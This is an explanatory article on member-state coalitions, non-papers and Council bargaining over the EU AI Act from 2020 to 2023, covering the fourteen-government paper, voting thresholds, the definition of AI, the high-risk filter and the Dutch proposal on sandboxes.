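# Member-state coalitions and non-papers in the Council on EU AI regulation, 2020 to 2023

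## How governments act together in the Council

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, in which the governments of the 27 member states amend and adopt laws, then had to agree on the text. Most of the Council's work on the Act took place in closed meetings of national officials. Governments that wanted the same thing often acted together through joint papers, parallel written comments and informal alliances. Denmark and thirteen other governments issued a joint paper on AI rules in October 2020, before the Commission proposed the Act. France, Germany and Italy circulated another in November 2023, in the last weeks of the negotiation.

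### What the Act contains

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Its main obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, which either are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or policing. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Lighter transparency duties apply to systems such as chatbots, whose users must be able to know they are dealing with a machine. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Council and the Parliament added these rules during the negotiations.

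### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 and presented it the next day to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. This group of national officials (the telecom working party) negotiated the Act line by line. It had met five times by mid-June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report from the Portuguese chair to the ambassadors. The chair noted general support for the law's aims and some concern that the definition of an AI system would cover ordinary software. Governments had put very little in writing, and most wanted time to work out a national position on a long and technical text.

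Officials outside the telecom field also dealt with the subject. Justice ministers discussed the proposal in June 2021, and papers released to the civil liberties group Statewatch include a report on a workshop about police uses of AI held that September.

Issues that a working party cannot settle go to Coreper, the committee of member-state ambassadors, and then to ministers. If the ambassadors agree on everything, ministers can approve the text without discussing it. Coreper settled the Council's position on the AI Act on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December, the official date in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Agence Europe, in *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, reported the adoption as news of 18 November. These dates suggest that much of the work is done before a text reaches ministers.

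That position, the "general approach", is the version of a law that the Council takes into negotiations with the Parliament. The Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023. Negotiators for the Council, the Parliament and the Commission then met in "trilogues" to write a common text, and after three days of talks they reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Its obligations were to apply in stages, and in June 2026 the Council approved an amendment that postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI built into products, to August 2028.

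### Who holds the pen

A different member state takes over the presidency of the Council every six months. Its officials chair the working parties and Coreper, and its ministers chair most Council meetings. Six presidencies handled the AI Act between the proposal and the political agreement.

| Presidency | Term | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | January to June 2021 | Commission proposal, first meetings of the telecom working party |
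| Slovenia | July to December 2021 | Examination article by article, written comments from governments, first partial redraft |
| France | January to June 2022 | Redrafts of further parts |
| Czech Republic | July to December 2022 | Complete compromise texts, general approach |
| Sweden | January to June 2023 | Parliament's position, first trilogue |
| Spain | July to December 2023 | Main trilogues, provisional agreement |

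Germany held the presidency when the fourteen governments issued their paper in 2020, and Belgium held it at the final adoption in 2024.

A presidency is supposed to be neutral. The *Handbook of the Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2018), written by the Council's permanent staff in the General Secretariat, calls it an "honest broker" and says that chairs damage their authority if they present their government's views. But it also says that proposing a compromise "inevitably means that political choices have to be made".

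Much of the influence in the Council comes from drafting. The presidency writes each compromise text, with help from the Council's staff, and the other governments respond to its wording. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), a delegation that dislikes a passage should propose other words in writing, and one that agrees should keep quiet, because silence counts as agreement in principle. So the presidency's wording tends to stay unless another government contests it.

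The presidency also sets the agenda, the speaking time and the deadlines for comments. It judges when a text is ready for Coreper, and in trilogues it negotiates for all 27 governments within the mandate they gave it. A presidency cannot impose a text that most governments reject, but it has considerable influence over the many provisions on which most of them have no strong view.

### The two voting rules

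The Council adopts most EU laws by qualified majority, and this rule applied to the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* gives two conditions for passing a Commission proposal, and both must hold at once:

- at least 55% of member states vote in favour, which means 15 of 27;
- those states represent at least 65% of the EU population.

Member states can stop a law without a majority by forming a blocking minority, which requires at least four states that together represent more than 35% of the EU population. Three states cannot block a law on their own, however large they are. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Thirteen states of any size can also block a law, because they leave only fourteen in favour, one fewer than the fifteen required.

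In the population figures that the Council of the EU used for 2024, the year of the final vote, Germany had 18.72% of the EU population, France 15.11% and Italy 13.25%. Their combined share of about 47% was well above the threshold, but the three could not have blocked the Act alone. They needed a fourth state, and even Malta, with 0.12%, would have been enough. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain that the requirement of a fourth state limits the ability of a few large states to join together and stop proposals.

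Small states have the opposite problem, since many of them together may still represent few people. In January 2020 ten governments, including Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, jointly asked for more openness in the Council's own work. On the 2024 figures, those ten represent about 14% of the EU's population. They could not block a proposal without recruiting either three more states or a couple of the largest ones.

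If the Commission refuses to amend its proposal, the Council can change it only by unanimity, according to the General Secretariat of the Council. A single government can therefore block the change. This gives governments a good reason to lobby the Commission while it is still drafting, as the fourteen governments did in October 2020.

### Why a group matters when nobody votes

Governments do most of their bargaining in meetings without formal votes. A working party takes no final decisions, and its chair can at most poll the delegations informally. Even ministers' votes usually reveal little about the bargaining. *The Backroom Legislator* (Hoffmann-Axthelm, 2021), a study of the Council written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found that most votes end in unanimous approval because governments have already struck their compromises by then.

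The voting rules still govern the bargaining, because the presidency needs a text that would pass if it came to a vote. It can usually note the objection of one mid-sized country and move on. Six countries with the same objection are harder to ignore, particularly if one of them is large, because two or three more might turn them into a blocking minority. The presidency then has a reason to redraft long before anyone asks for a vote. Hoffmann-Axthelm describes presidencies as having to "guess" from the general discussion which compromises are feasible. A joint paper removes some of the guesswork, since it lists the countries that share a position and the wording they prefer.

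The Council's working methods also encourage coalitions, which are a normal part of its procedure. Most interventions should last no more than two minutes, and chairs should avoid going round the whole table. The Council asks governments with identical positions to submit written input jointly wherever possible, and it encourages "like-minded delegations" to agree on a single spokesperson.

### Non-papers and other documents

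Governments do much of this coordination through "non-papers". *Non-paper* (Teasdale, 2012) defines one as an informal document, usually without explicit attribution, put forward in closed EU negotiations to seek agreement on a contentious issue. Its purpose is to test how others react to a possible solution "without necessarily committing the proposer". If the idea fails, a government can return to its earlier position without having formally changed it. ACT Wiki's *Non paper*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, lists another use, which is to leak the paper to lobbyists and later describe it as an old draft that nobody used.

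In practice, non-papers are often not anonymous. The ten governments that put forward their demands for openness in a non-paper in January 2020 were publicly known. More recently, ANSA's *Eleven EU countries propose a 'handbook' for overcoming veto in foreign policy* named all eleven governments behind a non-paper on foreign policy. Non-papers still lack formal status. They do not start a procedure, and governments may vote against suggestions they made in one. The Commission also writes non-papers. In July 2022 it circulated one on technical specifications for products, which Veale later obtained through a request to the Council (*Commission non-paper on a horizontal approach on common specifications*).

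Governments also use signed position papers to declare openly what they want, often for the Commission and the press as much as for each other. The distinction between position papers and non-papers is loose, and a non-paper with fourteen governments' names on it differs from a position paper only in status.

Written comments on a draft are narrower than a joint paper. The presidency sets a deadline, and each government goes through the articles and proposes changes to the wording. The comments are less quotable but usually more informative, because a government that praises "innovation" in a non-paper has to say in its comments which words it would delete.

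When the Council adopts a law, any government may have a formal statement entered in the minutes, and the Council publishes the statement along with the vote. The text is final by then, so a statement can record regret or offer an interpretation, but it cannot change the law. According to Parltrack's summary of a resolution on such statements, the Parliament recalled that the Court of Justice considers them not legally binding.

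### How anyone knows who wanted what

The Council marks almost all of its legislative working documents "LIMITE", which keeps them from the public until the law has passed, unless somebody requests them and the Council agrees to release them. Hoffmann-Axthelm found that the Council's staff released over 80% of the LIMITE documents that people requested in 2019. Statewatch used this process to obtain the comments that five of the 27 governments (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Portugal and Slovakia) made in November 2021 on the first twenty articles of the AI Act and four of its annexes.

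While talks continue, the Council is least willing to release papers that show national positions. In January 2023 the EU's General Court ruled against it in a case about working-party documents on a company accounts law. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023), none of the Council's arguments showed that disclosure would seriously undermine the process of making that law. The ruling did not grant an unconditional right of access, and people still have to request the documents, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council must grant access, on request, to documents* (2023).

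Eleven months later, the Council's staff answered a request about asylum law by sending fifteen documents and withholding five, all of which contained comments from member states. The staff argued that releasing those five would harm the Council's strategy for negotiating with the European Parliament. The correspondence is public because Austria's parliament put the Council of the EU's *Public access to documents* (2024) on its website. National parliaments receive Council papers to supervise their own governments, and some publish part of what they get.

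Leaks to journalists fill many of the remaining gaps, and for the AI Act they are often the only source from the time. They need some care because whoever leaks a paper has usually chosen which one to leak and when, and a leaked draft may not be the version that the governments sent.

A larger part of the negotiation was either never written down or recorded without the governments' names. Many working parties keep no minutes. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that public access to Council documents extends to the identity of the governments behind each proposal. According to Hoffmann-Axthelm, the Council responded by deciding to record the names only where it deemed this "appropriate". The Portuguese progress report of June 2021 is typical. It says that "some delegations" found the definition of AI too broad and "many delegations" found the high-risk requirements vague, but it names no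 country. Participants take their own notes, but these stay in the ministries. Telephone calls between capitals leave even fewer records, as do bargains in which a government gives way on one law to gain something on another.

Even after a law has passed, a government can ask the Council of the EU not to publish documents that reflect its individual position, so some of these documents may never become public. A coalition may therefore have had more members than are known. A government that appears on no list may have opposed the coalition, or it may have agreed and said nothing, as the rules recommend.

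## The October 2020 paper by fourteen governments

### Denmark answers the White Paper

The Commission opened the debate in February 2020 with a White Paper on AI, which set out its plans for comment. It suggested binding requirements only for "high-risk" AI. A system would normally count as high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. Hospital appointment software would normally be exempt because scheduling is not a risky use. A few uses, such as hiring and remote biometric identification, could count as high-risk in any sector. For other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label.

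The Danish Government supported an EU law on AI, writing in its response to the consultation that some uses carry serious risks that call for a "proportionate and risk-based regulatory framework at the European level".

The Danish Government wanted a narrow law. In a detailed annex, it asked the Commission to leave statistical models out of the definition of AI. It argued that high-risk AI should be "the exception rather than the rule", with a short and exhaustive list of sectors and an assessment of how probable the harm is. It also wanted lighter rules for systems that support a human decision than for those that decide by themselves, and doubted that telling people they are dealing with a machine would do much to empower them.

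For high-risk systems, though, Denmark accepted obligations. It wanted outside bodies to check the systems and doctors to have the final say when AI helps with a diagnosis. It opposed an outright exemption for small firms, arguing that their customers would ask for the certificate anyway.

Denmark was keenest on the voluntary label. It had already developed a prototype "data ethics seal", and a private Danish scheme was due to start by the end of 2020. Companies could choose whether to apply for the label, but those that held it would have to meet its criteria. The Danish government cited a 2019 Danish study in which 65% of citizens said a label would influence their choices, though this is weaker evidence than data on what people buy.

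### From ten governments to fourteen

Denmark found its first allies in the D9+, an informal group of governments that regard themselves as digitally advanced. Lucinda Creighton, a former Irish minister for European affairs, traced its history in a study for the think tank CEPA. Sweden's EU minister, Ann Linde, founded the group in September 2016 after the Boston Consulting Group urged nine "digital frontrunners" to act together. The nine were Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The Czech Republic and Poland joined in 2018, and Portugal and Spain followed in 2019 or 2020.

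The D9+ has no website, and any government that volunteers can chair it for six months. Creighton's interviews with officials and business representatives suggest that its meetings often produce little. She describes its members as friendly to technology but not opposed to regulation, which fits Denmark's reply to the White Paper.

On 22 June 2020, ten D9+ governments signed a declaration, *Responsible AI enabling the economy towards a post COVID-19 world*. They asked for a single market for AI and a "clear, operable and futureproof framework", but said little about what the framework should contain. They also promised to "engage with other member states in order to formulate a joint position".

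By early October, France, Latvia, Portugal and Spain had joined Denmark and nine other EU member states in a position paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. Denmark's influence on the drafting is clear, as the paper repeats the phrases "the exception rather than the rule" from the Danish reply and "operable and futureproof" from the June declaration.

Most of the signatories held economic, trade or digital portfolios, and none was a justice or interior minister. This may be why the paper does not mention facial recognition or policing, although Denmark had discussed remote biometric identification in its own reply.

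Thirteen governments did not sign the paper: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. They did not necessarily disagree with it. Germany, for example, had a procedural reason not to sign because it held the Council presidency.

But Germany also disagreed on substance. In its reply to the White Paper, the German federal government asked for a definition that would cover as many AI applications as possible. It wanted more than two levels of risk, a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents. It also questioned whether existing law was enough for AI below the high-risk level. The title of Global Government Forum's article, *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020), is an accurate summary of this position.

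### The argument of the paper

The fourteen governments began with the single market. They wanted one framework for the whole EU because companies would struggle to grow across borders under 27 national regimes.

The fourteen governments argued that the EU should examine its existing laws before writing new ones. They said that research, experiments and pilot projects could help establish where those laws fell short, and that new legislation should address the specific risks that existing laws did not cover.

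The fourteen governments also objected to the Commission's plan to judge risk mainly by sector and use. They said this would probably put too much AI in the serious-risk category and tie the law to the sectors where companies happened to use AI in 2020. They asked for an "objective methodology" that considers both the potential impact of a harm and its probability. Under that approach, a system that could in theory do grave damage but almost never does might rank below one that often does moderate damage.

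Here the group went further than Denmark had alone, since Denmark had called the Commission's two conditions a good starting point. Germany also disliked the conditions, but for the opposite reason. It feared they would miss dangerous uses outside the listed sectors. Germany also wanted to grade risks by severity and probability, so governments could agree on the method and still expect very different results.

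The signatories wanted a clear line between high-risk and low-risk AI, with few systems classed as high-risk. They did not want new requirements to duplicate existing ones, and all AI would still have to comply with existing law such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

Finally, the signatories turned to soft law, voluntary instruments such as self-regulation, labels and technical standards. A European label would show buyers which applications they could trust. The signatories expected companies to go beyond their legal duties to earn it, giving European firms an advantage over foreign competitors.

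The fourteen governments did not say what a high-risk system would have to do. They mentioned a certification procedure in passing, but none of the White Paper's specific requirements on training data, record-keeping or human oversight. They asked for a clear definition of AI without offering one. Denmark had taken a position on all of these points a few months earlier. The fourteen probably found it easier to agree that the regulated category should be small than to agree on the rules for systems in it.

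### Soft law and binding law

Many accounts reduced the paper to a request for soft law instead of regulation. Justicia, for example, reposted a press report under the headline *EU nations call for 'soft law solutions' in future Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2020), and IAPP's *EU regulators ponder potential avenues to address AI* (2020) described a coalition urging a "soft law approach". According to a summary of *Politico*'s report of 8 October, the signatories wanted existing rules or new soft-law instruments to govern most AI.

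Denmark and 13 other member states welcomed the Commission's intention to propose a framework. Where existing law does not deal with risks, they wrote, "we need to address these by a risk-based legislative framework". They described soft law as "a supplement to existing legislation".

Still, the misreading is understandable. The passage on soft law directly follows a warning against "burdensome barriers and requirements" and presents voluntary measures as the alternative. It also refers to supplementing *existing* legislation, so someone who read only that page could conclude that the signatories wanted no new law. Denmark's own reply had limited the label to AI outside the high-risk category, but the joint paper did not specify which AI the soft law was for. The most natural reading is that the fourteen wanted binding rules for a small number of systems and voluntary measures for the rest,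 though the wording was loose enough that a government hoping for less could also sign.

Research Professional News instead led with the call for an evidence-based approach. *Fostering global collaboration towards trustworthy AI* (2020), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, cited the fourteen governments' paper as support for rules targeted at high-risk uses. This reading is closer to the text than the headlines about soft law were.

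*Attention EU regulators* (2020), by the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, gave the paper its most hostile reading, counting it as part of a "strong anti-regulation position" among governments. That label is too strong, but the groups' main objection holds up on a careful reading. They agreed that an objective method for assessing risk was essential, but rejected the idea that it should keep the number of high-risk systems down. An honest assessment might find that many systems are dangerous, and the fourteen governments had said how large the category should be before anyone had carried one out.

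The signatories could answer that AI below the threshold would still be subject to the GDPR and other laws. EDRi and Access Now argued in effect that those laws leave it to the injured person to show the harm, which can be extremely difficult. For example, someone who stays away from a protest because the city uses live facial recognition would struggle to put a figure on the loss. The groups wanted mandatory human rights impact assessments for every use of AI. Much of the dispute was therefore about how well existing law protects people, and on that question Germany was closer to the campaigners than to the fourteen governments.

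### What the signatures were worth

Official figures for January 2020 put the EU's population at about 447 million. The fourteen governments represented about 233 million of them, or 52%.

| Group | Member states | Share of EU population | Under the Council's voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten D9+ signatories of June 2020 | 10 | 24% | Too few to pass or block a law |
| Fourteen signatories of October 2020 | 14 | 52% | Enough to block, too few to pass |
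| The fourteen plus Italy | 15 | 65.4% | Just enough to pass |
| The fourteen plus Germany | 15 | 71% | Enough to pass |

The ten governments in the June group could not have blocked a law by themselves. The four new signatories, mainly France and Spain, raised the group's share of the EU population far above the 35% needed for a blocking minority. The fourteen were still one state short of a qualified majority and also lacked the population for one. Germany and Italy were the only countries that could have closed both gaps with a single signature.

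The signatories were writing for the Commission while it was still drafting, before there was anything to vote on. But the Commission now knew that governments with enough votes to block a very broad law had concerns about one. It is less clear how seriously the Commission should have taken the threat, since fourteen governments that agree on general principles may well split over a specific article.

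The signatories also gained influence by holding five of the six Council presidencies that handled the AI Act between the proposal and the political agreement, though they could hardly have planned this. Slovenia held the other. Presidencies are supposed to be neutral, and the Czech and Swedish governments had changed by the time their turns came, but officials from signatory countries still drafted most of the Council's compromise texts.

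### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission presented its proposal as a continuation of the White Paper, with the aims of promoting AI and addressing its high risks. Many of the requests in the October 2020 paper have a counterpart in the proposal.

| Request of the fourteen | Proposal of April 2021 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| One framework for the single market | A regulation that applies directly in every member state | Yes |
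| New law only where existing law leaves a gap | A general law on AI, with its main duties limited to high-risk systems | Partly |
| Risk judged by impact and probability | A fixed list of high-risk uses; severity and probability matter when the Commission adds to it | Partly |
| High-risk AI as the exception | The Commission expected about 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk | Yes |
| No overlap with existing duties | For many regulated products, the AI checks form part of existing safety checks | Partly |
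| A clear definition of AI | A broad definition that includes statistical methods | No |
| Soft law | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI outside the high-risk category | Yes |
| A voluntary European label | No label | No |

Denmark had asked the Commission to leave statistical models out of the definition, but the Commission included statistical approaches in its list of AI techniques. The fourteen governments together had asked only for clarity, so in a narrow sense the Commission could claim to have answered them. Several of them raised the definition again once the Council began work on the draft.

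The omission of the label is more surprising, because the Commission had suggested it, Denmark had promoted it for months, and the fourteen governments had made it their most concrete proposal. Even the German government welcomed it, provided that companies had to renew it regularly and faced penalties for misuse. The Commission considered a voluntary labelling scheme as an alternative to binding rules, but chose to bind high-risk systems and leave the others to codes of conduct.

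The matches are poor evidence that the paper influenced the Commission. The White Paper already contained the risk-based approach, the worry about fragmented national rules and the principle that existing law should keep governing what it already covered, so the fourteen were largely endorsing the Commission's own plan on these points. Other requests also had support from elsewhere. Germany, for example, called for severity and probability to be considered.

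The paper is most likely to have influenced how the Commission defined high-risk AI. After the fourteen governments criticised the two-part test of sector and use, the Commission dropped it and listed specific uses instead. But Germany had criticised the test months earlier, and a list of uses across many areas of life addresses the German complaint at least as well. Separating the paper's influence from Germany's would require comparing the Commission's internal drafts from before and after October 2020. The paper probably made the Commission more confident about a narrow high-risk category, but there is little sign that it changed the basic design.

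### The D9+ after the AI Act

The D9+ kept issuing declarations after negotiations on the AI Act ended, and its requests gradually came to concern existing laws rather than new ones. Ministers signed *Effective and coherent digital regulation as a foundation for innovation and growth* in Dublin on 19 April 2024. They mainly wanted governments and the Commission to apply the EU's new digital laws consistently. They also asked for a review of the laws' combined economic impact and for "a high threshold for further digital regulation" in the next EU term. For AI, they recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

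The tone was sharper eleven months later, when thirteen countries met in Amsterdam in March 2025 and called for a digital rulebook that was "deregulated where possible", according to Brussels Signal's *Digital laws will not be watered down but EU open to review* (2025). Agence Europe also put "deregulation" in its headline. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, attended the meeting and told journalists she had no plans to water down laws such as the Digital Services Act, which covers online content.

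In the *Lisbon Declaration* (2025) of 17 October, thirteen governments asked for an ambitious "digital omnibus", a package that amends several digital laws at once. This process later led to the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Fourteen governments backed it in the *Luxembourg Declaration* (2026) of 8 June and also wanted the EU to consider "a more substantial revision" of its digital laws in the longer term. Twelve of them had signed Denmark's paper in 2020. The other two, Cyprus and Slovenia, replaced France and Latvia.

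## Definitions, high-risk rules, sandboxes and enforcement, 2021 to 2022

### The written comments of November 2021

In their 2020 paper, the fourteen governments asked for a clear definition of AI and a small high-risk category, but did not propose wording for either. A year later they had to be more specific, because the Slovenian presidency asked for written comments on the first 29 articles and four annexes of the Commission's proposal by 26 October 2021.

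Nineteen governments replied. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of more than 400 pages, collects comments from seventeen of them. A second Council table, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), adds comments from Hungary and Ireland. Luxembourg is the only one of the fourteen signatories missing from both tables. Seven other governments are also missing, including Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, and Germany, whose new coalition took office only that December.

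| Position on the definition of AI | Signatories of the 2020 paper | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it narrower | Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, France, Ireland, Netherlands, Poland, Sweden | Austria, Slovakia |
| Wanted a different one, only partly narrower | Portugal, Spain | None |
| Took no clear position | Finland, Latvia | Malta |
| Comments probably withheld | None | Bulgaria, Hungary, Italy |
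| Sent no comments | Luxembourg | Croatia, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Lithuania, Romania, Slovenia |

The Council removed some passages before releasing the tables. The order of the entries suggests that the missing remarks on the definition came from Bulgaria, Hungary and Italy, so the count of governments that wanted a narrower definition may be too low.

Even so, the eleven governments in the first row represented about 41% of the EU's population, enough for a blocking minority. The nine signatories among them, with about 37%, would have been enough on their own. The governments had submitted separate comments rather than a joint paper, and none had promised to vote together, but a presidency that wanted a majority could hardly keep the Commission's definition.

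The signatories wanted the definition changed for different reasons. Belgium pointed out that randomised medical trials use statistical methods and might therefore count as AI. Sweden worried that simple police databases might count too. Estonia wanted to cover only the more complex kinds of machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data. Portugal called the definition "absurdly vague" because it defined AI by a list of AI techniques that covered almost all computing.

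The member states disagreed more about the law as a whole. Denmark supported a general law on AI, while the Czech Republic still doubted that one was necessary and thought sector-specific rules might be enough. Belgium wanted companies and authorities to test the draft in practice, much as the 2020 paper had called for pilot projects before legislation.

### What counts as AI

The Commission had defined an AI system as software that uses at least one technique from a list in Annex I and produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people set. The list had three parts: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update the list by delegated act, a procedure for changing less essential parts of a law without passing a new one.

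Denmark wanted the definition of AI to require "a level of autonomy", since this separates AI from traditional software. It also asked for a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of a law) to exclude systems that only apply codified rules. It was "sceptical" of leaving part of the definition in an annex that the Commission could change, although it had not yet settled its position, and it asked the Council's lawyers whether something so central could count as a non-essential element of the law.

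Slovenia drew up the first partial redraft from the written comments and presented it on 30 November 2021, according to a 2022 progress report by the Council of the EU. The redraft kept Annex I but added that an AI system works by learning, reasoning or modelling. Many governments still found this too broad, so in June 2022 the incoming Czech presidency gave them four options in the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). They could return to the Commission's text, keep the redraft, limit AI to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, or limit it to machine learning alone. Either of the last two options would remove Annex I.

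The Czech presidency based the definition of AI in its new draft on machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, Agence Europe reported in July. By September, the presidency had added a recital excluding systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons", which is close to what Denmark had requested.

Slovenia, which no longer held the Council presidency, objected in *Slovenia non-paper on AI system definition* (Council of the EU, 2022). It argued that the Czech presidency was using the definition to settle the separate question of which AI the EU should regulate. Old expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, are still AI even if nobody wants to regulate them. Slovenia proposed to define AI broadly, following the OECD, and to exempt hard-coded systems in the article on the law's scope. It also warned that the Czech wording could miss genetic algorithms and other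 search methods whose results are just as hard to predict as those of machine learning.

The Council kept the Czech approach to defining AI. Its general approach of December 2022 defined AI as systems that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which JD Supra described as a way to distinguish AI from simpler software. The final Act dropped the list of techniques from the definition. Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital still excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people.

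Suppose a welfare office calculates housing benefit with a program whose rules were all written by officials. One rule might pay a certain sum if income is below a certain amount and the household has two children. Annex III classifies AI that decides who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk, so if the program counts as AI, it is subject to the Act's heaviest obligations.

| Wording | Is the benefits calculator AI? |
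|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Probably, as Annex I lists expert systems |
| Denmark, November 2021 | No, as it only applies codified rules |
| Czech option with knowledge-based approaches, June 2022 | Unclear, as written rules may count as encoded knowledge |
| Czech option with machine learning alone, June 2022 | No |
| Slovenia, October 2022 | Possibly, but the law would not apply to it |
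| General approach, December 2022 | No, as people wrote all the rules |
| Final Act, 2024 | No, for the same reason |

In October 2022, Ireland pointed out a possible loophole in the exclusion, in one of several national replies that the Council of the EU circulated under the title *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). A decision tree is a machine-learning method that finds rules in past cases. The welfare office could train one on old benefit decisions, have an expert adjust the resulting rules, and then install them as ordinary code. The word "solely" should keep such a system within the law's scope, but an inspector who saw only the finished rules might never know where they came from. A year earlier, Ireland had complained that the definition was too broad.

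A more basic objection to a narrow definition is that a claimant who loses a benefit because of a badly written rule is no better off than one who loses it because of a badly trained model. EDRi and Access Now had argued in 2020 that existing law leaves too much for the injured person to prove, and a narrow definition leaves people harmed by simple software in that position. Slovenia's paper gives the best answer, taken from the Commission's impact assessment, which is that the EU was regulating AI separately because AI can be opaque, complex and unpredictable. A written rule is usually none of these. This is a fair reason to treat the two differently, though it does not help the claimant much.

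The final text reflects all three of Denmark's concerns, but Denmark deserves little of the credit. At least ten other governments wanted a narrower definition, the OECD's own definition already mentioned autonomy, and the Parliament had moved towards the OECD's wording. Slovenia got the international definition it wanted, but the exclusion of hand-written rules stayed in the recital on the definition.

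### Which listed uses are high-risk

The Commission's proposal classified every AI system with a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. Several governments thought this would cover harmless tools. In November 2021, Denmark asked that a listed system count as high-risk only if a concrete assessment also found that it posed a high risk. Finland wanted to explicitly exempt neutral and beneficial uses. Slovakia thought the list was too short and suggested considering the addition of insurance, transport and journalism.

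The Czech options paper turned the Danish idea into an additional test, or filter. Under one option, providers (the companies that supply AI systems) would judge their own systems against general criteria. Under another, a system would be high-risk if it made the decision itself, or if the information it gave a human decision-maker mattered enough. For instance, a program that rejects loan applications by itself would be high-risk, but one that fills in a minor field on a bank clerk's screen might not be.

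This resembles Denmark's 2020 reply to the White Paper, which asked for lighter rules where a human makes the decision. The Czech presidency cited the guidance on medical software as its model, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

By September 2022, a listed system was high-risk under the draft if its output was not "purely accessory" to the decision and could therefore lead to a significant risk. Three of the 2020 signatories, all D9+ members, then each made a different request.

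- The Netherlands wanted to delete the filter. Its comments called the extra layer unnecessary and a source of legal uncertainty, because a provider cannot always know how customers will use its system.
- Finland feared that the filter would not exempt enough. In its comments it proposed removing the word "purely" and replacing binding Commission rules on the test with guidelines.
- Estonia wanted an explicit list of exempt uses. Its reply, in the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*, described systems that advise human decision-makers as among the most problematic for fundamental rights.

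Estonia made the most detailed case against the "purely accessory" test. It expected some providers to contractually limit customers to accessory uses of a system and then ignore actual use. It also cited four years of experience with the GDPR, where unclear scope had weakened both compliance and enforcement. In case the other governments kept the test, Estonia suggested making high-risk status the default and the exemption a limited exception.

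The general approach followed that fallback. A listed system was high-risk unless its output was purely accessory and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. Germany, which had sent its own comments in September, voted for the text but said in the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022) that it saw "some need for improvements".

In the trilogues, the negotiators replaced "purely accessory" with something closer to Estonia's list. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a system with a listed use can escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and does one of four things:

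- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement;
- prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a model that scores welfare claimants for likely fraud could not be exempt. A model that sorts a welfare office's incoming forms by subject could be exempt.

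The provider still makes this judgement itself, although it must document its reasoning and register the system. The Dutch objection therefore also applies to the final Act. In September 2023, during the trilogues, EDRi, Access Now and more than a hundred other civil society groups called the filter a dangerous loophole, because companies with an interest in avoiding the rules would decide whether the rules applied to them. Authorities can use the register to look for wrong assessments, but they have to find and challenge each one individually.

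Governments also disagreed over who could change Annex III. The Czech Republic had wanted any change to require a new law, and the Netherlands and Poland wanted member states to have more say. The final Act lets the Commission add or remove uses by delegated act. Removal was one of the Czech options and was not possible under the original proposal.

### The Dutch paper on sandboxes

The Commission's proposal allowed national authorities to set up regulatory sandboxes for AI, where companies would also get advice on how the law applies to their products. The Netherlands' position paper *Regulatory Sandboxes* (September 2022) argued that the draft did enough for participating companies but too little for everyone else.

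The Netherlands' main idea for sandboxes was "regulatory learning", meaning that authorities should use what they learn in a sandbox to improve supervision, guidance and the law itself. Its argument was partly about fairness. Sandboxes have few places, and companies that get one receive free advice their competitors do not. The Netherlands thought this was justified only if the lessons also reached the rest of the market. Authorities in other countries could then use those lessons too, instead of working out the same answers themselves.

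The paper came with draft articles. Each participant would agree a plan with the authority, including the legal question they wanted to answer. At the end they would write an exit report on what they had learned. The Commission, the AI Board (a body of national representatives) and the European standards organisations would have to take these reports into account. The Netherlands also wanted common admission rules, so that companies could not seek out the most lenient country.

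This paper came from the Dutch government alone, but Belgium copied several of the amendments into its own comments of October 2022 and marked them as "submitted in support of the NL proposal".

Article 57 of the final Act adopts much of this. It lists evidence-based regulatory learning among the aims of sandboxes. Participants follow an agreed plan, and the authority writes an exit report that includes the lessons learned. The authority can publish the report only if both it and the company agree, as the Netherlands had proposed. National authorities also send annual reports to the EU level, but the standards organisations have no duty to use either kind of report.

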